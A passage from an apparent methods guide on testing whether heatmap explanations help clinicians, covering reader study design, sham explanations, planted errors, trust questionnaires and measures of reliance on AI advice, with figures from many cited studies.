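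*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a text version of this test, in which 173 online workers guessed a classifier's output for hotel reviews and then edited the reviews to lower the classifier's confidence. They made an average of 7.5 edits per review. None of the explanations helped them guess the output, but the weights of a simple model and descriptions of a more complex model's overall behavior did help them edit. Both kinds of explanation described the model as a whole, unlike a heatmap of a single X-ray. The results suggest that people can learn which changes affect a model without being able to predict its answer on a new case.

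### Spotting errors and irrelevant cues

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) recruited 950 online workers for *HIVE*, a set of tests for comparing types of explanation. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with a model's prediction and an explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM explanations, participants accepted 72.4% of correct predictions and 67.2% of wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but without a group that saw no explanations, we can't tell how much the explanations contributed.

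In another task, participants saw four heatmaps of the same photograph, one for each of four possible species, with the names hidden. When the model was right, they picked the correct species 71.2% of the time. When it was wrong, they picked the correct species only 26.4% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance, although they could identify the model's choice 53.6% of the time.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. A model trained on wrong labels got a median rating of 1 or 2, depending on the heatmap method, but participants rated it low mostly because they could see that the breed names were wrong. A model that relied on the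 background got a median of 2 or 3. Most participants said its heatmaps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, repeated the exercise with 200 people. They added a group without explanations and warned half the participants about possible irrelevant cues. Among unwarned participants, the median rating for a model that relied on such a cue was 4 without explanations and 3 with heatmaps, which suggests some doubt but not rejection. A warning didn't lower the heatmap rating. Warned participants rejected the model, with a median of 2, only when they saw a different kind of explanation, which measures the influence of a concept named in advance. These medians are rough, since warned participants without explanations rated the faulty model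 above the sound one.

The same paper describes a test that uses a hospital tag. The researchers pasted the tag onto hand X-rays of the youngest children and trained a model to estimate age. To check whether the model relied on the tag, they added it to other X-rays and counted how often the answer switched to the youngest group. They classed a model as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time and as sound if it happened less than 10% of the time.

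A test needs both a faulty model that relies on the tag and a sound model that ignores it, because someone who rejects every model will catch all the faulty ones. It also needs images that contain the tag, since heatmaps can't highlight it otherwise. Even then, heatmaps can mislead. The faulty model's heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that coloured only the tag, where 1 means identical. The sound model's heatmaps scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a clinician might well conclude that it relied on the tag too.

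### Few tests with clinicians

Few researchers have given clinicians tests like these, even in 2025 and 2026. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Most of the studies that examined understandability used ratings, and one found that clinicians' comprehension often differed from their own assessment of it.

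*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians three types of explanation for a model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate. It asked them, as such studies usually do, whether each type improved their understanding of the model, and participants reported that all three did. But the researchers told participants that the model had flagged all five example patients as high risk, so the study could not test whether they could predict the model's outputs for those patients.

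Some researchers check whether clinicians can read an explanation correctly, which is a more limited test than whether they understand the model. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, physicians correctly answered a question about an explanation made of simple rules, then unanimously asked the developers to drop it. One wrote "False security." The physicians doubted that the explanation would help anyone understand the model, and feared that it would make the model look simpler than it was.

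Developers may also use another AI model in place of the clinician. For *WeNLEX* (2026), which generates written explanations of chest X-ray classifications, researchers asked a medical image model to work out the classifier's output from the explanation alone, from the explanation and image together, and, as a baseline, from the image alone. Testing with a model is quick and cheap, but it doesn't show what a radiologist would understand. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models in this role can give an answer without using the explanation.

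Researchers can reasonably ask clinicians to predict specific parts of a radiology model's output, but not all of it. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) argues that forward prediction has limited use in radiology because the predictions are nuanced and each label has its own complex explanation. A chest X-ray model may give separate probabilities for a dozen findings. No radiologist could be expected to predict that it will put the chance of a partly collapsed lung at 62%, and failing to do so would reveal little about the heatmap. A researcher can instead ask whether the model will report pneumonia, whether it will still do so with the lower lung covered, or whether removing the lead letter would change its answer.

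Kayser and colleagues tested error detection instead. They gave 85 doctors and medical students 80 X-rays each, with one suggested finding per image, and simulated a model that was right 70% of the time. Participants judged whether the finding was present, with a heatmap, a written explanation, both or neither. However, a doctor can judge whether "pneumonia" is right by reading the X-ray, without understanding the model. The condition without explanations provides a baseline, but if participants do better with an explanation, it may have helped them understand the model or only pointed to something in the lung that they had overlooked.

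### Why understanding may not improve diagnosis

A clinician at work normally sees the model's output, so she needs to judge whether it is right, not predict it. The *HIVE* results show that judging and predicting are different skills. The radiologist who learned from the faithful overlay that her model relied on the lead letter could have done well on a prediction test, but she diagnosed no better than she would have alone.

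Baer and colleagues accept that an explanation that helps people predict the model's output may not improve the decisions they make with the model. They still consider success at prediction a minimal requirement, because an explanation that fails in a simple, controlled task is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This is reasonable for explanations meant to work by improving understanding, but an explanation can also help in other ways. For example, a heatmap that happens to draw a radiologist's eye to a small nodule may improve her diagnosis even if she cannot predict what the model will do on the next case.

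## The task, cases and comparison conditions of a reader study

A reader study tests directly whether a heatmap improves diagnosis. Clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases under two or more conditions, and a researcher compares their answers with a reference diagnosis. The FDA, the US regulator, explains how to run one in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022). The guidance is for companies running fairly large studies of software that marks suspicious areas on scans, but most of it also applies to a pilot of a heatmap.

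### A decision that the heatmap could change

The task should be a decision that clinicians make in practice. For example, in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists whether each of 90 chest X-rays called for a follow-up CT scan. The FDA recommends a yes-or-no answer of this kind, and suggests that readers can give a rating on a finer scale immediately afterward. Researchers can use the rating to detect small shifts in opinion, and the yes-or-no answer to see whether a shift would have changed the patient's care.

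Sometimes no explanation could change the decision. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, tested a model that predicts whether a badly injured patient's blood will fail to clot. When asked what they would do next, clinicians gave the same answers before and after seeing the model's output. The researchers attribute this to certain standard steps that emergency departments take with such patients whatever a model predicts.

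Difficulty matters for a similar reason. If readers are right on 96% of cases without help, a perfect heatmap can add only four percentage points (a ceiling effect). In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), primary care physicians working without AI put the correct skin disease first only 11.5% of the time. Readers who start this low have little knowledge for judging the advice, and wrong advice can hardly lower their scores (a floor effect). A study can also have a floor effect for one kind of error and not for another. Bernstein and colleagues planted wrong advice on four X-rays with cancer and eight with no cancer. Without AI, the radiologists missed the cancers only 2.7% of the time, so wrong advice had plenty of room to do harm. But they asked for an unnecessary CT on 51.4% of the readings of the other eight, so wrong advice could at most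 double that rate.

Overall accuracy means little when most findings are absent. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The team favoured X-rays on which earlier radiologists had disagreed, to make the task hard, but only 7% of the possible findings were present. A reader who answered "absent" every time would have been right on 93% of them, compared with 91% and 90% for the two groups of radiologists. It is better to report separately how many of the present findings readers caught and how many of the absent ones they correctly ruled out.

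The choice of readers also affects how much an explanation can help. Kyrimi and colleagues suspected that their clinicians were too experienced to gain much from one. Kayser and colleagues recruited doctors and students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialists, because they wanted people who knew enough to question the advice and were still likely to use it. This is sensible if non-specialists will use the tool, but if it is for consultant radiologists, a pilot with students may show a benefit that the consultants wouldn't get. The FDA asks for readers who resemble the intended users, and warns that a few readers from one clinic may not represent them.

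### What to compare the heatmap with

A reader study of an explanation can have up to five comparison conditions. The scores here are invented.

| Condition | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Readers with no AI | 70% |
| Readers with advice alone | 78% |
| Readers with advice and a heatmap | 80% |
| Readers with advice and a sham explanation | 80% |
| The AI by itself | 84% |

Comparing only readers who had no AI with readers who had advice and a heatmap would show a gain of ten points, but eight of those come from the advice. To isolate the effect of the explanation, a study has to compare advice alone with advice plus heatmap, and here that difference is two points. The sham, which looks like a heatmap but carries no information about the model's reasoning on the case, adds the same two points, so the two-point gain seems to come from having any overlay.

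The FDA generally considers reading without the software the most relevant comparison. That comparison is right for a company that wants to show its product is useful, but it can't separate the effects of the product's parts. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) separates them by having participants diagnose chest X-rays with no AI, with the AI's diagnosis alone, with the diagnosis and an optional heatmap, or with the diagnosis and four similar images that physicians had labelled.

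The two key conditions should differ only in the heatmap, with the wording of the advice and any confidence figure kept the same. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a study of suspicious breast findings, radiologists' accuracy rose by 2.8% when they had a heatmap together with the AI's certainty, but did not improve with a heatmap alone. If researchers had tested only the combination, they might have attributed the gain to the heatmap.

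Measuring the AI's score on its own takes no reader time, since the researcher only has to run the model on the cases. This score helps to explain a gain in the readers' scores. In the invented example, the AI scores higher than every group of readers, so anything that makes readers follow it more often will raise their scores, even if it doesn't help them judge when the AI is right.

Five conditions are too many for ten readers with an hour each. A pilot of that size should compare advice alone with advice plus a heatmap, and add a sham if there is time for a third condition.

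### Sham explanations

The idea of a sham explanation comes from Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They took it from an older psychology experiment in which a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said she had to make copies, which is not a reason to go first.

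Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, for example that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten saw informative ones, which covered calorie needs, body mass index and the app's level of certainty. People gave similar trust ratings with empty and informative explanations, and mostly lower ratings without explanations. Four people in each of the two groups with explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without them did.

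With groups of ten, this result is only suggestive. If explanations made no difference, a split of none in one group and four in the other would turn up about 9% of the time. The app was a dummy with no algorithm behind it, so even the "real" explanations described calculations that never took place, and the experiment compared detailed wording with empty wording. Still, the researchers' recommendation to use a placebo explanation as a baseline is a good one, because only then can a study attribute an effect to what the explanation contains.

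A sham heatmap needs the same colours, smoothness and coloured area as the real ones, and it should fall somewhere believable. A simple way to make one is to use the heatmap from another patient who received the same advice, but how uninformative it is depends on the finding. A heatmap for an enlarged heart will still fall on the heart, whereas one for a small nodule will usually miss the nodule. Colin and colleagues, in their work with online workers, used a sham that coloured whatever stood out in a picture. On an X-ray that may be the nodule itself, and then the sham gives the reader information about the patient but none about the model.

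A sham that looks wrong can also distort the comparison. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. If a sham colours the patient's shoulder and readers stop following good advice, the real heatmap will look helpful by comparison. Even a plausible sham can put people off. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?*, people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer of them followed the AI when it gave a convincing but unfaithful explanation than when it gave none. A study with a sham therefore still needs an advice-only condition. If readers do equally well with the heatmap and with advice alone, but worse with the sham, the heatmap gave no benefit and looked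 better than the sham only because the sham did harm.

Expectations can also shift without any overlay. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected to do better when they believed an AI was assisting them, although it was a placebo. Most reported noticing its support, but their ratings after the task were no different. To keep expectations equal, the researcher can describe both overlays to readers in the same words, as two versions of the explanation. This deceives the readers, so an ethics committee has to approve it and the researcher should tell them the truth afterwards.

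### Ten readers and two sets of cases

In a pilot, each reader should normally work under every condition, so that the study compares her with herself. Radiologists differ a great deal in skill, which makes small separate groups hard to compare. Suppose five radiologists read with heatmaps and another five without. If one who scores 85% swapped groups with one who scores 60%, each group's average would move by five points and the gap between the groups by ten, which is more than most heatmaps could be expected to change it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists and still judged separate groups impractical for detecting anything but very large effects.

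This creates a new problem, because readers change as they go along. They get used to the software, and later they get tired. If everyone reads with advice alone first and with heatmaps second, and practice is worth four points, the heatmaps get credit for those four points. Counterbalancing deals with this by having half the readers start with each condition. Here is a plan for ten readers and two sets of cases, X and Y:

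| Readers | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Set X, advice alone | Set Y, advice plus heatmap |
| 4, 5 | Set Y, advice alone | Set X, advice plus heatmap |
| 6, 7 | Set Y, advice plus heatmap | Set X, advice alone |
| 8, 9, 10 | Set X, advice plus heatmap | Set Y, advice alone |

Five readers start with each condition, and five read each set under each condition. If set X is easier, both conditions benefit equally. Six readers start with set X and four with set Y, because ten doesn't divide by four; eight or twelve readers would divide evenly. The researcher should randomly assign readers to the places in the table and shuffle the cases within each set separately for each reader.

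The plan assumes that practice helps equally in both orders. This assumption fails if readers who start with heatmaps learn which areas the heatmaps tend to highlight and use this knowledge in the block without them. The heatmaps would then seem less useful than they are. To limit this carry-over, Kayser and colleagues told participants that each condition used a different AI model and made them take three-minute breaks between conditions.

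Kyrimi and colleagues used a similar plan with 16 clinicians and ten cases. Their explanation was a text listing which facts about the patient raised or lowered the predicted risk. They sorted the cases into two sets of matched complexity and the clinicians into two groups of matched expertise. Every clinician first assessed all the cases without the model. One group then saw the first set with the prediction alone and the second set with both the prediction and the explanation, and the other group did the reverse. Each clinician saw the two conditions in random order.

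The design was sound, but the explanation had little opportunity to change clinicians' judgments, because the team used only cases that the model got right and the predictions nearly always matched what clinicians expected. Trust was no higher with the explanation (p = 0.82). Clinicians gave higher risk estimates with it for patients who had the clotting problem (p = 0.048), but this was one of five comparisons between the two conditions. If the explanation had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 23% chance of at least one result below 0.05. Kyrimi and colleagues describe the study as a pilot from which they learned lessons for a larger trial, and the main lesson is probably about the choice of cases.

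In both plans, each reader sees a case under only one of the two conditions. Alternatively, every reader can read every case under both conditions, in separate sessions. The FDA calls this design "fully-crossed", and it gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. Readers may remember cases from the first session, so the FDA's guidance recommends a gap (washout) of at least four weeks between sessions, or data to justify a shorter one.

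In one of the three designs Agarwal and colleagues used, radiologists read the same 60 patients' cases in four sessions at least two weeks apart. Their answers moved towards an AI prediction they could see in the current session, but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session, which they had apparently forgotten. However, they got faster as they became familiar with the software, so a study that measures reading time needs to counterbalance the order of conditions even if the washout period between sessions works.

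### Before or after the advice

The researcher must also decide whether readers give their own answer before they see the advice. Answering first gives a pilot a reading without AI for every case and shows which answers the advice changed, but it also alters how readers use the advice.

Fogliato and colleagues tested this. Eleven of their veterinary radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray, and eight had to record provisional answers before they could reveal it. Final answers matched the AI on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second. The gap is small partly because most findings were obviously absent. When the AI flagged a finding as present, radiologists agreed 71% of the time if they saw the flag at once and 65% of the time if they had answered first. On findings where the team expected radiologists to agree, those who saw the AI's output at once were more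 accurate than those who answered first when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Both groups spent about the same time on each image.

The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. If readers in a pilot behaved like this, there would be almost no revisions for a heatmap to influence. For example, if ten readers each read 20 cases per condition and disagreed with the advice on 30% of them, there would be 60 disagreements per condition and, at a rate of 5%, three changed answers. Switches were more common in the heart-attack pilot by Alattal and colleagues, where clinicians also answered first. Because the rate varies, it is one of the most useful things for a pilot to estimate.

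The same experiment illustrates how much a mark on the screen, even one far less conspicuous than a heatmap, can affect what radiologists report. A red triangle appeared beside a finding whenever the AI's confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 48% of findings with a confidence just above this threshold and 20% of those just below it, although the AI's confidence was nearly the same. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's output, the figures were 40% and 25%.

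The FDA raises two further objections to having readers answer before they see the AI's output. Readers look at each case for longer, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. They may also put less effort into the first answer because they know that help is coming. The FDA's remedy for the reduced effort is to leave the AI out of a random share of cases and to tell readers this only after they have answered. To even out the effort, Xu and colleagues had both groups decide twice, including the group that saw the AI first. For a pilot about heatmaps, the simplest answer to both objections is to use the same order in both key conditions, since the second look then adds equally to each.

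Readers should see the explanation at the same point in their work as clinicians who will use the tool. If the finished product shows the heatmap as soon as the image opens, a study in which readers answer before seeing the heatmap may underestimate both its benefits and its harms.

### Wrong advice

A reader study needs both good and bad advice, because a heatmap is supposed to help clinicians tell them apart. If all the advice is right, readers do best by always agreeing, and any explanation that persuades them to agree will look helpful. The study by Kyrimi and colleagues has this weakness.

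Wrong advice can come from the model's own mistakes or from planted errors, which the researcher invents. To use the model's own mistakes, the researcher runs it on a large collection of cases, keeps its real outputs, and selects cases to get the desired share of errors. Kayser and colleagues did this to simulate an accuracy of 70%, which they chose so that there would be enough errors without making the model seem useless. Bernstein and colleagues planted errors and used no AI. A radiologist on their team wrote the advice for all 90 X-rays and made 12 of the results wrong. In a mammography study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 8 of the 30 suggestions were wrong by design.

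Real errors are the ones clinicians will meet, but models often fail on cases that are hard for people too. If readers get only 40% of these cases right, the advice may have misled them, or they may simply have found the cases hard. A condition without AI can show which is true. Planting errors can also solve this problem, because the researcher can give half the readers right advice on a case and the other half wrong advice on the same case. But planted errors can be absurd, and a reader who notices a mistake that no real model would make may distrust the AI for the rest of the session.

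The number of errors involves a trade-off. If a model is right on 90% of cases, a set of 40 contains four errors, which is very few to measure anything with. Lowering the accuracy to 70% gives 12 errors, but it also changes the overall result. Let $a$ be the share of cases on which the advice is right, and let $\Delta_{\text{right}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ be the change in readers' accuracy that the heatmap brings when the advice is right and when it is wrong. The overall change is

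$$\Delta = a\,\Delta_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose a heatmap makes readers more inclined to agree with the model, so that their accuracy rises by two percentage points on cases the model gets right and falls by six on cases it gets wrong. In a study where the model is right 70% of the time, the heatmap lowers readers' overall accuracy by 0.4 points. In a hospital where the model is right 90% of the time, it would raise accuracy by 1.2 points. A study that includes extra model errors should therefore report the two changes separately, then weight them by how often the model would be right and wrong in practice to estimate the overall effect. This estimate is still approximate, because readers who often see the model fail will probably trust it less when it is right.

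The FDA advises against choosing cases by how the software performed on them, because a set with extra errors can't provide a fair estimate of how well a product works for its intended patients. A pilot of a heatmap is meant to answer a narrower question. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an experiment with clinicians, balanced its cases specifically to measure responses to inaccurate advice. Both approaches are reasonable as long as nobody presents results from the second as the product's performance in a hospital.

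Planted errors can strongly affect readers. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, misses rose from 2.7% to 33% when the advice wrongly called a cancer case normal. They rose to only 20.7% in another session, in which the pretend AI also drew a box around the suspicious area whenever it called an X-ray abnormal. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort, which they could then spend on the X-rays without boxes. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same images for the fourth time, and practice could have had the same effect. The figures also come from five radiologists and four cancers, or 20 readings per session, so the improvement is only two or three fewer misses.

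### Heatmaps that give the error away

Planted errors are riskier when the study also shows a heatmap. Suppose a model correctly reports a nodule at the top of the right lung, and its heatmap colours that spot. To create an error, the researcher changes the advice to "enlarged heart" but leaves the heatmap unchanged. The reader rejects the advice because the heatmap colours the lung, not the heart. The researcher then concludes that heatmaps help clinicians catch errors, even though the edit created the mismatch.

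When a model makes a real error, such as wrongly reporting an enlarged heart, the software computes the heatmap for "enlarged heart", so the colour usually lies over the heart. The false alarms that Chapagai and colleagues studied fit this pattern. The altered case contains a clue that most real errors lack, so the study will exaggerate what heatmaps can do.

In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, three radiologists rated how clinically correct each explanation was, separately from whether the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, low-rated explanations helped participants notice the mistake, and high-rated ones misled them into agreeing. If a researcher leaves the old heatmap in place, every error comes with a poor explanation.

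The clue can also point to the right answer. If the researcher changes "nodule" to "normal" but the colour stays on the nodule, the heatmap shows the reader what the advice leaves out. Hand-drawn heatmaps carry the same risk. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues had a senior radiologist draw theirs to mark the area most likely to be diseased, and a drawing that marks the true lesion will contradict advice that understates it.

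A team can recompute the map for the false category, since Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap for any category the model knows, including "enlarged heart" on an X-ray with a normal heart. But the model found little evidence for that category, so the map may be faint or scattered, which is again a clue. It is safest to use the model's real errors with their own heatmaps. A team that needs planted errors can show the cases to a few colleagues outside the study and ask them to pick out the altered ones. If they can do so from the heatmaps alone, the readers probably can too.

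### Preparing the readers and the answers

Readers need to know what the colours mean before they start. Otherwise, misreadings like those in the myopathy study will be mixed up with the effect of the heatmap. Fogliato and colleagues gave their participants a ten-question test and let them begin only once they had answered every question correctly. The instructions should be neutral, without promises such as "the heatmap will help you find errors".

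Practice cases let readers make beginner's mistakes before scoring starts. The FDA recommends that readers practise on both normal and abnormal cases, none from the test set. Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists 50 example patients with the AI's output. It makes sense to include some wrong advice, because otherwise readers may start the study trusting the AI too much and lose that trust partway through, in whichever condition they are working in at the time.

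No patient depends on the answers, so readers may be less careful than they are at work. Kayser and colleagues doubled the pay of the top 20% of participants. Agarwal and colleagues offered a randomly chosen subset of their radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus, and the chance grew as their stated probabilities came closer to the reference diagnosis. Under this rule, radiologists do best by stating what they believe, whereas a prize for the top fifth could tempt someone in the middle to gamble. Bernstein's team falsely told its six radiologists that two colleagues, one of them a senior radiologist, would compare their performance. This was part of a larger cover story that one radiologist didn't fully believe. The team excluded that radiologist and so lost a sixth of its readers.

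All the scores depend on the reference diagnosis. Biopsies had confirmed every cancer in Bernstein and colleagues' X-rays, and CT scans had shown that the other patients had no nodule. Many chest findings have no such test, so researchers rely on expert opinion. Agarwal and colleagues averaged the probabilities that five chest radiologists gave, and counted a finding as present if the average was above 50%. Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it. They had favoured X-rays on which those radiologists disagreed, so some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. Experts who set the reference shouldn't also be readers, as the FDA points out. The experts also shouldn't see the model's advice or heatmaps, because these could sway them and make the AI look more accurate than it is.

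Finally, the researchers should write down the main outcome, the analysis and the rules for excluding readers before they collect any data, preferably in a public registry. Agarwal and colleagues and Kayser and colleagues both did so. In a small study that measures accuracy, confidence, time and trust, at least one result will often look significant by chance. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards, as long as they label those analyses as exploratory. Fogliato and colleagues, for example, found that seeing the AI's output from the start mainly affected findings that weren't urgent, and they reported that they had thought of this analysis only after seeing the results. A pilot's plan can also state which results would change the design of the next study, for instance that the team will choose harder cases if readers score above 90% without AI.

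## Measuring trust, reliance and over-reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so a clinician can show one without the other. A radiologist who reports a clear lung, then changes her answer after the model suggests pneumonia, has relied on the model. If she tells a researcher that she has faith in the model, she has expressed trust. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) notes that most evaluations focus on understanding, trust and performance, a list that leaves out reliance.

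### Trust questionnaires

Jian and colleagues published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000, before today's medical AI, for automation in general. Participants rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system," and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system." Jian and colleagues found that the two sets of answers were almost perfect opposites, with correlations of about −0.95, so many researchers reverse the distrust answers and average all 12 into one score.

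Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people, who each watched one video of an AI working well and one of an AI failing. Scores clearly separated the two. A chatbot that answered simple questions correctly averaged 4.57 for trust, and one that said 50 was bigger than 5000 averaged 2.00. But the correlation between trust and distrust was only −0.70, and a statistical model with two factors fitted the answers better than a model with one. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust and never merging them.

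Merging trust and distrust answers into one score can give clinicians with very different opinions almost the same result. Suppose a radiologist has seen a model do well on fractures and badly on nodules, and gives 5 to every trust and distrust statement. After the researcher reverses the distrust answers, her average is 4.2. A colleague who has barely used the model and answers 4 throughout gets 4.0.

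The evidence for using two scores is not conclusive. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes misread negatively worded statements, which can make those statements look like a separate factor regardless of their content. Even their two-factor model missed one of the standards for good fit that they had adopted. Their participants were also members of the public watching videos, not clinicians using a tool.

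Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues proposed a shorter trust scale for AI that explains itself in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). It has eight statements, each rated on five levels of agreement, including "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable" and "I like using the system for decision making." They adapted most of the statements from older scales and inferred the new scale's reliability from this overlap instead of testing it directly.

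Some of the statements are poorly suited to a pilot of heatmaps. One is about how quickly the tool works, which a heatmap doesn't change. Another is that the user can count on the tool "to be correct all the time". If a model is right on 85% of cases, a well-informed reader should disagree with that statement, but disagreeing lowers the score.

Hoffman and colleagues intended the scale for people with considerable experience of the tool, and recommended measuring trust repeatedly during a study. In a pilot where each reader works under two conditions, this means giving the questionnaire after each block, because a single questionnaire at the end can't show which condition the reader is rating.

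### When trust should fall

Trust in a model is useful only when the model performs well. Researchers call trust "calibrated" when it matches the model's performance, and by this standard a clinician should distrust a poor model. In the lead-letter example, the faithful overlay made the radiologist rightly suspicious of the model, but a developer who measured only trust would have recorded the overlay as a failure.

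Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed X-rays of arms and hands to 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Average trust in the AI, rated from 0 to 5, fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among the students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among the qualified radiographers. This fall seems reasonable, because the AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations. However, nobody told the participants which diagnoses were correct, so they may have been reacting to advice that merely looked wrong. Sixteen people also gave no final rating, and their trust may have been higher or lower than that of the others.

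A pilot can test whether clinicians' trust is calibrated by including a good model and a poor one and describing both in the same way. A helpful explanation should widen the gap between clinicians' trust in the good model and their trust in the poor one.

Even a good questionnaire predicts behaviour only roughly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice. Their answers therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. A tired clinician may follow a tool she doesn't trust, and another may trust a tool that has never changed her mind because its advice always matches her own judgement.

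### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure of behaviour is agreement, the share of final answers that match the advice:

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{\text{final answers that match the advice}}{\text{all answers}}$$

A clinician and a model that are both usually right will agree on most cases even if the clinician never sees the model's advice, so high agreement doesn't prove that the advice influenced her. The researcher therefore needs to know how often the clinician's answers match the model's when she hasn't seen the advice.

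Switching comes closer to what a developer wants to know. The researcher counts how often a reader adopted the advice when her first answer conflicted with it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates this rate separately for right and wrong advice. A heatmap that helps readers judge the advice should increase switching to right advice or reduce switching to wrong advice, without worsening the other rate.

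This works only if readers answer before they see the advice. For experiments in which they don't, *Beyond AI advice* estimates the rate from a separate group that has no AI. Let $p_0$ be the share of that group whose answer to a case matches the AI's, and $p_1$ the share among readers who see the advice. Then

$$\text{Acceptance} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

If 60% of readers would have agreed with the advice without seeing it and 80% agree when they see it, acceptance is 0.2 divided by 0.4, or one half. The researchers set the rate to zero whenever readers moved away from the advice. This is risky in a pilot with five readers per group, because even if the advice had no effect, chance would raise agreement in some cases and lower it in others, and setting the negative rates to zero would leave an apparent effect.

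### Relative reliance on the AI and on oneself

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that many researchers now use. Relative AI reliance is the share of a reader's mistakes that she corrects when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of her correct answers that she keeps when the advice is wrong:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right}}{\text{first answer wrong, advice right}}$$

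$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right}}{\text{first answer right, advice wrong}}$$

The numerator and denominator of each fraction are counts of readings. The first measure is another name for the rate of switching to correct advice. When only two answers are possible, the second measure equals one minus the rate of switching to incorrect advice.

Suppose ten readers each read 20 yes-or-no cases, and the advice is right on 70% of them. These are invented results for the 200 readings:

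| First answer | Advice | Readings | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 105 | 105 |
| Wrong | Right | 35 | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | 36 | 27 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 24 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 21 out of 35, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 27 out of 36, or 75%. Overall accuracy rises from 70.5% to 76.5%, but accuracy on the 60 readings with wrong advice falls from 60% to 45%.

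Neither measure counts the 129 readings in which the reader's first answer matched the advice, because a reader who keeps her first answer may not be relying on the advice. That leaves about seven readings per reader, split between the two measures. Skilled readers contribute the fewest readings to relative AI reliance, because they make few mistakes for the AI to correct, so their score on that measure may depend on one or two hard cases.

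Researchers need to report both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because a reader who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only listed the features that mattered. But relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. The examples seem to have made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right.

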